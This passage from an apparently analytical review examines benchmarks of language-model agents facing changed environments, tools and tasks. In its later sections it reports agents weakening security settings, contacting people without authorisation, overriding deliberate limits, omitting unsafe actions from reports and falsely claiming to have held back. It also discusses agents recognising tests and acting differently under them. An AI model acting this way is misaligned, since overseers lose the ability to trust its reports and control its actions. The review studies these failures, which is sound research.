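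AGNI keeps a change only if it makes the original reference solution fail, and this selection also affects the size of the gap. Suppose that out of 100 possible changes to a computer, 90 make no difference to an agent and 10 each lower its success rate by 30 points. The average loss is 3 points, but it is 30 points in a test that keeps only the 10 harmful changes. Keeping only those is reasonable in a test of adaptation, since a harmless change gives the agent nothing to adapt to. But the gaps then don't predict how much an agent's performance will fall when somebody updates a computer.

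Singh and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 for changes that measurably lower the success rate of a weaker or less careful agent. They then chose the final 345 pairs from 892 candidates. They grouped the candidates by several features, including how far the change had lowered the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and Ministral-14B, and drew from each combination of groups. The average gap therefore depends partly on how many pairs they drew from the difficult groups.

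GPT-5.4-mini is also one of the seven models tested, and it has the largest gap on TB-2. If the sampling gave extra weight to changes that hurt GPT-5.4-mini, the selection would account for some of that gap and some of the model's fall in the rankings. The swap between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 is better evidence that ranks really change, because neither model was used to build or choose the pairs. Publishing the gaps for all 892 candidates would show how much the sampling matters.

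### Scoring realism

Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate the realism of each change on two scales from 1 to 5. "Occurrence plausibility" measures whether the underlying condition could arise in practice, and "realization fidelity" measures how faithfully the modified environment reproduces it. For example, logs in an unexpected encoding are a common problem on computers that exchange files with Windows. Commands also commonly fail for lack of permission, but a nohup command that will not start a particular server is harder to imagine.

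Over the 345 pairs, plausibility averaged 3.77 and fidelity 4.44. GPT-5.5 gave 72% of the changes a 4 or 5 for plausibility, but only 27 changes (8%) received a 5, the score for documented or widely recognised failures. Ten changes received a 2, which means the condition is possible but contrived.

AGNI did not use these scores to decide which pairs to accept. They are weak evidence of realism because the same model invented the changes and rated them, and it rated each only once. The judge did see the actual modifications and was instructed to trust them over the designer's description, but ratings from system administrators on at least a sample of the pairs would be more convincing. A plausible change may also be rare, and neither scale measures how often agents would encounter it.

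### Training on changed tasks

AGNI can also produce training material. Singh and colleagues took 8,000 tasks from Endless Terminals, divided them into halves and made three training sets of equal size:

- The **clean** set has all 8,000 tasks in their unchanged form.
- The **unpaired** set has one half unchanged and the other half changed.
- The **paired** set has one half of the tasks, each in both forms.

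They trained Qwen3-8B mainly with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. They also tried ECHO, which adds training in predicting the terminal's output. The evaluation used the 140 Endless Terminals pairs, which share no tasks with the training sets.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Unchanged tasks | Changed tasks | Points lost | Share lost |
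|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO, clean set | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO, clean set | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO, unpaired set | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, paired set | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| GRPO, paired set with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that ordinary training raises scores but does not narrow the adaptation gap. The gap did widen considerably in points, but as a share of success on the unchanged tasks, the loss stayed at 80% with GRPO and fell to 62% with ECHO. Although the ECHO model never trained on a changed task, it did almost as well on the changed tasks as the GRPO model that had trained on 4,000 of them, and far better on the unchanged ones. Learning to predict what a command will do may make a model better at detecting when the command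 does something else. Training with ECHO on the changed tasks would be an obvious next experiment.

Using changed tasks in GRPO training clearly helped, raising success on new changed tasks from 11.1% to between 27% and 30%. The evidence for pairing is weaker, because the paired set beat the unpaired one by only 1.9 points on changed tasks. With eight runs on each of 140 pairs, that is about one standard error even if every run is independent. The paired set used half as many distinct tasks, though, so pairing may be a good choice when tasks are scarce. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also did better with the paired set, scoring 35.5% on changed tasks compared with 24.6% after clean training.

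It is less certain what the models learned, because AGNI made the changes for both training and evaluation. A model could have learned to look for a misleading script or a strange configuration setting, which would help more on AGNI tasks than on changes from another source. The gains carried over to TB-Lite, but they were small, from 2.7% to 5.0% with the paired set, and AGNI made TB-Lite's changes too. Xie and colleagues raise a related objection to training agents on errors inserted by hand, which may not resemble the errors agents make themselves. They instead train a model to recover from its own failed runs, and report that its success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. That benchmark uses unchanged tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the training would help with novelty.

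In the last row of the table, the model had to label the purpose of every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Singh and colleagues then tried rewarding particular patterns of labels and commands, which mostly taught the model to produce those patterns. One reward encouraged it to try new fixes after diagnosing a failure. The model then used a "diagnose" or "revise" label within two commands after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1%. Another reward made final checks far more common, but the model declared the task complete in only 0.3% of runs. These results don't show that diagnosis is useless, because the model can produce the label without diagnosing anything. They do show that, although diagnosis was linked to success in the earlier runs, rewarding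 signs of it doesn't necessarily make the model more successful.

### Newer models under a different test

GPT-5.5, the strongest of AGNI's seven models, dates from April 2026. Another test of paired tasks, *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes more recent models. It lets a coding agent work on a software project for a while, saves the agent's complete state and runs two continuations from that point. In the "Clean" continuation nothing happens, while in the "Shifted" one something relevant changes, such as a collaborator editing the same code. The test has 120 scenarios, each with nine possible moments for the change, and all 17 systems did worse in the Shifted continuations.

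| System | Clean | Shifted | Points lost | Clean successes that also succeeded when Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 42.6 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 43.7 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 37.7 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 33.7 | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 23.7% | 8.6% | 15.0 | 31% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 12.5 | 35% |

The newest and strongest systems lost by far the most points. The last column gives what Huang and colleagues call the conditional retention rate. The differences there are much smaller, and Kimi-K2.6 has the best rate of all 17 systems.

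DeepSeek V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 each lost between 17 and 30% of their original success rate on AGNI's three sets, but more than 60% on SWE-Shift. The difference between the tests must account for much of the larger drop, so the SWE-Shift results don't show that newer models adapt worse than GPT-5.5 did in AGNI.

One reason is that the Shifted continuation has to pass additional checks. Some of these catch failures that any user would care about. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's solution passed all 39 original tests, but the agent had deleted a feature that a collaborator had just added. Other checks concern procedure, such as whether the agent rechecked the current state after its last edit. AGNI uses the same success criterion on both sides of a pair, so its gap is easier to interpret.

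In scenarios where a tool's interface or permissions change, and in those where earlier evidence goes out of date, no system succeeded in both continuations. Huang and colleagues examined four such cases in detail with GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed the Clean continuation too in all four, so the zero for joint success in those cases is not evidence about the effect of the change.

Chance also affects the results, because a model may act differently each time it continues from the same state. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 24.8% of Shifted continuations, but it succeeded in both the Shifted and Clean continuations in only 20.3% of cases. In the other 4.5%, it succeeded in the Shifted continuation and failed in the Clean one. Two Clean continuations from the same state would also sometimes have different outcomes, so even a harmless change would produce a retention rate below 100%. Running a second Clean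 continuation would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

Disclosure seems to help less in SWE-Shift than in AGNI. Huang and colleagues gave five systems a notice of the change, then added an up-to-date view of the project, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together, the three steps raised the paired success rate by 6 to 9 percentage points, to 11–18%. Removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems, which suggests that the agents were still relying on an outdated record of the project.

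## How change arrives in deployment and in tests

A tester usually makes one change and chooses when to make it. Most changes in deployment come from people updating their own software with no particular agent in mind. Such changes are well documented in the tools that language-model agents call. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a program called a server offers an agent a set of tools, each with a written description.

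In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested remote MCP servers from 1,869 repositories every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They also collected the release histories of 515 servers, with 9,273 versions in total, an average of 18 per server. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. MCP is a young standard, so older software may change more slowly.

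### Six differences

| | Standard trial | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One novelty | Several tools may change together, and more changes follow |
| Timing | One sudden switch | Often many small releases |
| Duration | Until the end of the trial | Some changes last, while outages pass |
| Memory | The tester resets the agent between trials | The agent may keep notes from earlier work |
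| Feedback | A score after every task | Sometimes late, sometimes never |
| Origin | Somebody designed it to matter | Usually a by-product of ordinary updates |

Each release is a sudden change for the agent, but a series of small releases can look like gradual decline. Suppose each of 18 releases lowers an agent's success rate by one percentage point. A monitor that compares performance just before and after each release would probably miss every one of these drops, which total 18 points. A monitor that also compares current performance with the original level would have a much better chance of detecting the decline.

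An agent that permanently stops using a tool after an outage goes without a useful tool once the service returns. Most standard trials don't penalise this, because the old conditions never come back. Ye's test with interchangeable tools is an exception, since in one branch the first group of tools started working again.

Late feedback is a problem for any agent that detects changes by counting failures. The Angry Birds and Monopoly agents learned the result of every game as soon as it ended. If a coding agent's mistakes are found only 200 tasks later, a monitor that tracks its success rate will detect a change at least 200 tasks late.

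The origin of a change affects how much harm it does. AGNI keeps only changes that break a known solution, whereas developers generally want existing users' software to keep working. They also tend to document updates. In the release histories that Liu and colleagues studied, the two most common changes were edits to a tool's description and additions of new tools. An agent that reads the current description is in effect told about the change, so a test that doesn't disclose its changes can be harder than deployment in this respect. The exception is a change that comes without notice, such as a server that stops working.

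### False alarms when change is rare

Changes are also far more frequent in tests than in deployment. In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, 20 people practised on 10 ordinary Angry Birds levels and then played 15 levels with novelties. A player who reported a novelty on all 15 would have been right every time, though the researchers guarded against blind guessing by asking players to describe what had changed.

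Suppose a detector catches 95% of changes and raises a false alarm in 5% of unchanged episodes. If $b$ is the share of episodes that contain a change, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95\,b}{0.95\,b + 0.05\,(1-b)}.$$

| Episodes with a change | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

In the last row, 100,000 episodes would include 100 changes, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also raise 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 episodes. The detector is equally good in every row, and only how often changes occur differs.

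In deployment, plausibly about one task in a thousand is the first to encounter a given change. The number of working MCP servers falls by about 3% a week. If an agent depends on four such servers and does 100 tasks a week, roughly one task in 800 will be the first to encounter a server that has stopped working. Counting modified tools would raise the rate.

Having 53 false alarms for every real one does little harm if the agent responds to each alarm by rereading a tool's description. But if it stops work and calls a person each time, that person will soon learn to ignore the alarms. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct when one episode in a thousand has changed.

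Waiting for repeated alarms also helps if the change lasts and false alarms are independent. Two alarms in a row would be correct 27% of the time, and three in a row 87%. But by the third alarm, the agent would have worked through at least three changed episodes, and an outage might already be over. False alarms with a common cause, such as an unusually hard batch of tasks, would also tend to occur in a row.

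The standard trial does penalise false alarms, but the penalty depends on how many unchanged tasks come before the switch. With 20 such tasks, this detector would have a 36% chance of reaching the switch without a false alarm, and with 999 it would have practically no chance.

### Tool servers after several updates

Liu and colleagues used their record of MCP changes to build a test with 123 servers, 1,272 tools and 201 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the developer and rewrote the servers' code, making one of 11 kinds of change in each round, but had to keep the original functions. Twelve models attempted the same tasks with the original servers, again after three rounds of changes, and again after five. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, graded the results from 1 to 10.

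| Model | Original | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | 6.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | 5.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | 5.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | 4.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | 4.32 |

Nine of the 12 models scored lower after five rounds than with the original servers. The stability score, calculated for each task, is a model's average over the three stages minus the standard deviation. This score can mislead because it ranks Gemma above GPT-5.1, which scored higher at every stage.

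Liu and colleagues write that the changes disrupted the agents' previously stable workflows. That seems doubtful, since the agents started each task afresh with the current tool descriptions and had no old workflow to disrupt. A simpler explanation is that the updated tools were harder to use. In one example, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city and found all the trains. With the updated tool, it followed the new description to another tool for looking up station codes, then searched only one pair of stations. Its score fell from full marks to 5.

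To check whether the simulated updates were realistic, they also ran 86 tasks on old versions of 50 real servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the old ones, a drop of 12.3%, close to its 13.7% drop in the simulated updates. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 4.1% on the real servers and 5.3% in the simulated updates. The similar results are encouraging, but the real-server test replaces current versions with older ones, the reverse of an update. An old version may lack features that the tasks need, which would lower scores even for an agent that adapts perfectly.

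### One shop in 200 versions

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, a system that generates many versions of an environment from one original. The original is a simulated online shop with 1,000 products, 50 customers and 51 tools. ProEvolve represents the shop as a graph. Its points stand for kinds of information, such as a customer's identity or an order number, and its links show which tools lead from one to another. A change to the graph therefore updates every tool and data format that depends on the changed part.

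ProEvolve builds 50 chains, each of which starts with the original shop and changes it three times. The first change adds a capability, such as paying in instalments. The second adds shortcuts, such as a tool that directly retrieves everything a customer has bought. The third removes or disables some tools or data. This gives 3,000 tasks and 200 environments, apparently counting the original once per chain. The figures below are the average share of each task's stages that the agent completed.

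| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

After the removals, GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 with the original shop. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to repeated calls to tools that no longer worked. The models tested are from 2025, so the scores themselves are out of date.

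They call such comparisons counterfactual because a single controlled edit separates the versions. But only neighbouring versions differ by one edit, and they measure every change against the original shop. The version with tools removed is three edits away from the original. GPT-5 scored 11 points lower on it than on the original, and 32 points lower than on the version just before it. The tasks also differ, because ProEvolve draws new ones from each version, so some of the gains from shortcuts may reflect easier tasks.

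The tests' different handling of tasks probably also explains why their results seem to conflict over which changes are harmful. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, adding a tool had the worst effect, lowering scores by 0.96 points on average, while removing one lowered them by only 0.13. The tasks there stayed the same, so a new tool was mostly a distraction, and the simulated developer removed only what the old functions could do without. In ProEvolve, new tasks can use added tools, and removals are meant to take capabilities away. Neither test shows that adding tools harms agents in general.

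In ProEvolve, Li and colleagues also gave agents a memory of their work in earlier versions of the environment, either as the raw record or as a summary. Most models then made fewer tool calls but completed no more tasks than they did without memory, and often fewer, presumably because the record described tools that had changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with both kinds of memory, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved with the raw record and got worse with the summary. A standard trial would not reveal this kind of failure because it wipes memory.

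### Updates that build on one another

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses chains of versions, in three settings. The first consists of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, each extended to four or five versions. In one task, the agent always has to publish a web page on a particular port, but successive versions change how it deploys the page, where the file belongs, who may write to the file and which branch of the project the agent must use. Each version inherits the earlier changes. The instruction changes along with the environment, and nothing changes while the agent is working, so this is mostly a test with disclosed novelty.

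Across eight models, agents solved an average of 43.6% of the versions but only 21.5% of the complete chains. Xu and colleagues take the lower figure as evidence that success on single steps doesn't carry over to an environment that keeps changing. However, a chain counts only if the agent solves every version, so an inconsistent agent would score lower on chains even if the versions were identical. If results on each version were independent, agents would complete fewer than 2% of five-version chains. Running the original task five times would show how much of the drop comes from inconsistency alone.

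The chain score is still useful to anyone who needs an agent to work after every update. GPT-5.5 solved more single versions than Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.8% against 53.8%) but fewer complete chains (31.8% against 39.3%).

The second setting follows the real history of 12 software projects, in chains of 5 to 15 updates. The agents solved 27.9% of the updates on average. After each update, Xu and colleagues replace the agent's solution with the project's real one, so that a failure doesn't affect later updates. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it means agents don't have to deal with their own earlier mistakes, as they would in real use.

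The third setting comes closest to gradual and recurring change. The agent answers multiple-choice questions about a user's preferences after a history of roughly 600 messages. For example, a user likes strenuous hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and takes up gentle walks after recovering. No message states that a preference has changed. The eight models averaged 47.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

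Xu and colleagues also tested EvoMem, a memory that keeps old entries along with what replaced them and why, so an agent could recover an old rule if, for example, a developer reversed an update. EvoMem raised the share of completed terminal chains from 21.5% to 27.6%. But the terminal agent had no lasting memory without it, so the gain may come from having any record of earlier versions. In the software projects, solved updates rose by only 0.4 points. Comparing these results with ProEvolve's suggests that a memory is safer when it records which version each entry applied to, but neither study tests that directly.

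### Several disturbances at once

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a grid game that combines several disturbances. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees only the 25 squares around it, and sees some of them incorrectly, and its moves sometimes fail. Hazards spread, the "weather" changes every 25 steps, the game moves the agent to another square every 50 steps, and the agent's movement and sensing become less reliable every 100 steps. Five models each played 50 maps at each grid size.

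| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The main results include no games without disturbances, so we can't calculate an adaptation gap from them. Many successful agents also finished before the later disturbances arrived. Excluding Qwen3, successful games averaged 23 to 43 steps on the smallest grid, which is before the first jump, and 42 to 85 on the largest, which is before the agent's own abilities changed. A fast agent can therefore win here without adapting, like the blicket agents that answered before the rule changed.

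The map design may also explain some of the low scores. The default map has two keys and two special squares, each of which gives a key half the time if the agent has enough energy. If a special square works only once, even a perfect player would miss the third key on a quarter of maps, unless a hidden square contained one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe the games as solvable, but the success rate of a player who sees the whole map would be a better benchmark than 100%.

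They also tested one disturbance at a time, with five games per setting. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped every 10 steps, and they suggest that the jumps helped it explore. But with five games, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 22 points, so most of the variation in win rates could be chance. Agents also get more warning in the game than they would with many real changes, because they are told in the instructions that the environment can shift and can see in the event log when it has.

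### Whether test scores predict reliability

A test can closely resemble deployment and still predict it badly, so test results need to be compared directly with deployment results. The best evidence comes from robotics, where researchers can run the same system in a simulator and on a real robot. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) proposed measuring the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is near zero, the simulator is useless for predicting which system will do better on the real robot.

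Recent studies differ widely on how well simulated results predict real ones. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success on three tasks, using its own simulation platform. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models and found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 between their simulated and real rankings, depending on the measure. Every model did worse in reality, and the gap was largest on tasks that require precise alignment or complicated contact, such as hanging up mugs. These studies used different robots, tasks and kinds of correlation, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they do show that a simulator's predictive value has to be measured for the tasks in question. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns against inferring predictive value from how realistic the simulator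 looks.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a learned simulator that predicted how a robot's performance would vary across several kinds of unfamiliar conditions, with a correlation of 0.86 for the strongest system. The simulator underestimated absolute success rates, so a tester could use it to find out which kinds of change are most harmful, but not how often the robot will fail. Most results for agents that control robots by writing code come from simulation alone, according to the same survey.

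None of this shows whether an agent that recovers quickly in NovPhy, AGNI or EvoArena will be more reliable in deployment. To find out, someone would have to score several agents on such a test, deploy them on the same work, and compare their scores with how well they handled real changes. The old MCP servers come closer to this, but they are still a test rather than a deployment.

Moving an agent from a game to a more realistic simulator provides weaker evidence. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, did this with an agent built for Angry Birds and CartPole. They stress that, besides a planner, agents in real environments need a scheduler to decide when to carry out each planned action and an execution engine to carry it out and monitor it. Angry Birds requires little scheduling because the game waits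 for the next shot. Such a move can show that a design is general, but people adapt the agent to its new environment. Success there would not mean that the agent's Angry Birds score had predicted it.

### Whether agents recognise a test

A test score would also mislead if agents behaved differently because they recognised the test. Injected changes can look contrived, as with a nohup command that fails only for one server. An agent that took this for a test might check its work more carefully than usual, which would make its score too high. Mistaking a real fault for a test could be worse, because the agent might treat the consequences as unreal.

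Novelty tests provide little evidence about whether agents suspect they are being tested. A planted file called "solution.sh" should look very suspicious, yet the agents that ignored Engländer and colleagues' planted solutions showed no suspicion in their written reasoning. This is some evidence that those models weren't looking for signs of a test. In the grid game, there is little for the agent to suspect, because it learns from its instructions that it is playing a game and should act robustly under uncertainty.

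Testers could measure how easily their environments can be recognised as tests by showing a model the opening steps of runs from tests and from ordinary use, and asking it which is which. If the model does no better than chance, an agent of similar ability probably can't tell them apart either. If it does much better, testers could compare how often agents check their work in tests and in ordinary use.

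### Why testers still need artificial changes

Real changes make poor test material. Liu and colleagues wanted to use old server versions throughout, but many no longer ran because of dead web addresses and incompatible components. Earlier benchmarks that relied on live services became unstable for similar reasons. If a service changes between two agents' runs, a tester can't tell whether the second agent did better because it was more capable or because the service had changed. With an artificial change, the tester can give every agent the same test and repeat it a year later.

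The tester also knows what caused a failure, or can find out by undoing the change. When an agent fails after a real update to several tools, finding the tool responsible may take longer than the original task. In the grid game, a tester can switch off every disturbance except one, but the comparison then needs many more than five games.

Injecting changes is useful because real ones are rare. At one change per thousand episodes, a tester would have to watch about 100,000 episodes to see 100 changes, while an artificial test can include 100 in 200 episodes. If the tester reports the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, anyone who knows roughly how often things change in their own setting can put both rates into the formula above to get a realistic estimate of how many alarms will be correct.

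The false alarm rate is the harder of the two to measure well. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 unchanged episodes with no alarms. NovPhy's trials have at most 40 unchanged tasks each, and most of the design effort in these tests goes into the changed tasks. Unchanged tasks are easier to add because nobody has to invent a novelty for them.

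## When the right response is to stop

NovPhy and AGNI both assume that an agent can still complete its task after the change. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) points out that many other agent benchmarks also assume that agents can complete every task.

Assuming that every changed task has a solution makes failures easier to interpret, but it also means that persisting is never wrong. An agent that keeps trying until something works loses only time, while one that stops and reports a problem fails the task. Training on such tasks could strengthen the habit of persisting. Singh and colleagues trained models on 4,000 changed tasks that all had solutions, so a model could never earn a reward by stopping.

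### A fault or a deliberate limit

Outside a test, an obstacle may be a fault to repair or a limit that someone set on purpose. Singh and colleagues give the example of a directory that has become read-only, where an agent could adapt by restoring write access and finishing the task. This is a sensible repair if a faulty update removed the permission, but it overrides the administrator if they locked the directory to preserve its files for an audit. The error message can be the same in both cases, and a grader that checks only the finished work would record both as successes.

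Whether the agent should ask first depends on how likely the obstacle is to be deliberate and on what a mistake would cost. Suppose asking costs $a$ and always settles the matter, overriding a deliberate limit costs $c$, and repairing a fault costs nothing. If $q$ is the probability that the obstacle is deliberate, going ahead without asking has an expected cost of $qc$. It is therefore the better choice only if

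$$q < \frac{a}{c}.$$

If asking takes 10 minutes and undoing the damage would take 16 hours, the agent should go ahead only if $q$ is below about 1%. If the damage would take one minute to undo, asking is never worth the delay.

When faults and limits produce the same error message, the message doesn't help the agent estimate $q$. Looking for an explanation elsewhere on the computer does help, though perhaps not enough. Suppose one in ten such obstacles is deliberate, and people leave a notice for half of the deliberate ones. An agent that searches thoroughly and finds no notice can lower its estimate from 10% to about 5%, which is still well above 1%.

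### Pairs with one task to decline

A benchmark from July 2026 tests whether language-model agents know when not to act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as email, travel booking and retail orders. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline the other, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. The two tasks differ in one controlled respect, which can enter in three places:

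- **The request** (132 pairs). In one pair, the user asks the agent to find the boarding pass for a particular booking number and save it. The other version leaves out the number, and the inbox contains several boarding passes.
- **The environment** (63 pairs). The agent has to work out where the user was during two peaks in heart rate. In the other version, the location log gives contradictory places for the second peak.
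- **The tools** (68 pairs). In half of these pairs, the second version lacks a tool that the task requires. In the other half, the tool is there but returns an error every time.

The two tasks differ from the start, and only the agent's own actions change anything while it works. AgentAbstain therefore tests whether the agent can tell two nearly identical tasks apart, whereas the standard trial tests whether it notices that familiar conditions have changed.

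About half of the pairs ask the agent to take an action, such as sending an email or cancelling a flight. For these, software checks the agent's log for consequential actions, and GPT-5.4 reads the final message to judge whether the agent declined. To pass the first task, the agent must take every required action and not decline. To pass the second, it must take none of the actions it should avoid and must tell the user about the problem. The other pairs ask only for information, so the result depends on GPT-5.4's judgment of the answer.

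The instructions to GPT-5.4 include the response the designers expect, which could influence borderline verdicts. However, Liu and colleagues report that its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators and judges from two other model families. In a separate check of the tasks, three outside annotators each rated more than 92% of 40 sampled pairs as well designed.

### Why the pair needs a joint score

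An agent that always acts scores 100% on tasks it should carry out and 0% on tasks it should decline. An agent that always declines scores the reverse. A test with only one kind of task would therefore rank either the reckless agent or the useless one at the top. Averaging the scores over equal numbers of both kinds doesn't solve the problem, because both agents would score 50%.

Liu and colleagues therefore count a pair as correct only if the agent gets both tasks right, so both of these agents score zero. An agent that ignores the content and randomly chooses whether to act on each task, acting with probability $p$, gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

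The choice of score also matters for real models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried out 91.7% of the tasks it should have and declined 43.6% of those it should have declined. These rates average 68%, but the model got both tasks right in only 39.7% of pairs.

### Results for 17 models

Each model attempted each task once. The last column below counts only the pairs in which the model carried out the task it was supposed to, so inability to do the task doesn't affect the result.

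| Model | Both tasks right | Declined correctly, given that it carried out the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% |

All 17 models got both tasks right in fewer than 60% of pairs, and 13 of them did so in fewer than 50%. The group doesn't include newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better.

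The top two models are effectively tied, since each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, but their strengths differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 90.5% of the tasks it should have and declined 65.4% of those it should have declined. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out 76.5% and declined 79.0%, making it the only model that was better at declining than at acting. Someone mainly worried about irreversible mistakes would prefer Opus, while someone who gives clear and harmless instructions might prefer Gemini.

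Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, because a model's success on one task of a pair was almost unrelated to its success on the other (average correlation −0.10). This result supports a narrower claim because, as they acknowledge, an agent need only take the required actions and not decline to pass the first task, however well or badly it does the work. A model strongly inclined to act will therefore do well on the first task and badly on the second, whatever its ability. Comparing restraint with ability would require a separate measure of how well each model solves tasks.

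The reason for declining made a large difference. These are the average shares of pairs that the 17 models got right:

| Reason to decline | Where the pair differs | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary tool is missing | Tools | 67% |
| A necessary tool always fails | Tools | 56% |
| The agent discovers a risk while working | Environment | 55% |
| The request lacks a necessary detail | Request | 51% |
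| The request has several possible meanings | Request | 39% |
| The request is drastic and irreversible | Request | 36% |
| The request contradicts itself | Request | 33% |
| Sources of information contradict each other | Environment | 28% |

Models did best when a tool was missing or broken, perhaps because they had no easy way to continue. But when two sources disagree, an agent can pick one and answer confidently.

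Most of the failures occurred even though the agent had the relevant information. Where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the relevant evidence. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label saying that a document was confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. Similarly, AGNI's weaker models often recognised a change but did not revise their approach.

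In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have declined, they took no consequential action but never said that anything was wrong. In 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting. In another 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have held back. An objection can also come too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The traveller would have lost the seat by then, even if the model's final message sounded careful.

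Agents were also no more cautious when their actions had consequences. GPT-5.4 classified 63% of responses as refusals for tasks that would change something and 62% for tasks that only involved getting information.

### Unsafe responses to ordinary errors

Jha and colleagues studied how agents respond to everyday errors, such as a missing file, an unavailable web page or a lack of permission, when nobody is trying to attack or mislead them. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent took at least one action that the researchers classified as unsafe and of medium or high severity. Agents searched far beyond the task, contacted people without authorisation, weakened security settings or made false claims about their results. They left about half of these actions out of their final reports to the user.

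The errors probably triggered this behaviour, since it almost disappeared without them. In 406 successful runs on the same kinds of task without errors, Jha and colleagues found one unsafe action of medium severity and none of high severity. But the 65% covers only runs with an error and depends on which errors the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often agents behave unsafely in ordinary use. For GPT-5, the model they tested most, more than half of the runs with an error involved the same one, a web page that the agent could not find. The classification is also somewhat uncertain, because a second language model that re-examined a sample of runs agreed 82% of the time on whether they contained unsafe behaviour.

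On AGNI's changed tasks, the models that adapted well took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on average than on the unchanged ones, while those that adapted poorly took less than one extra turn. In the runs that Jha and colleagues examined, however, agents that behaved unsafely took more steps than agents that met an error and remained safe. Both findings are correlations, and a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do both good and harm. Still, they suggest that limiting the number of steps would prevent some harm but also some legitimate recoveries. In a preliminary analysis, Jha and colleagues found that such limits made agents much less useful. More reasoning didn't reduce unsafe behaviour, although it helped some models on AGNI's tasks.

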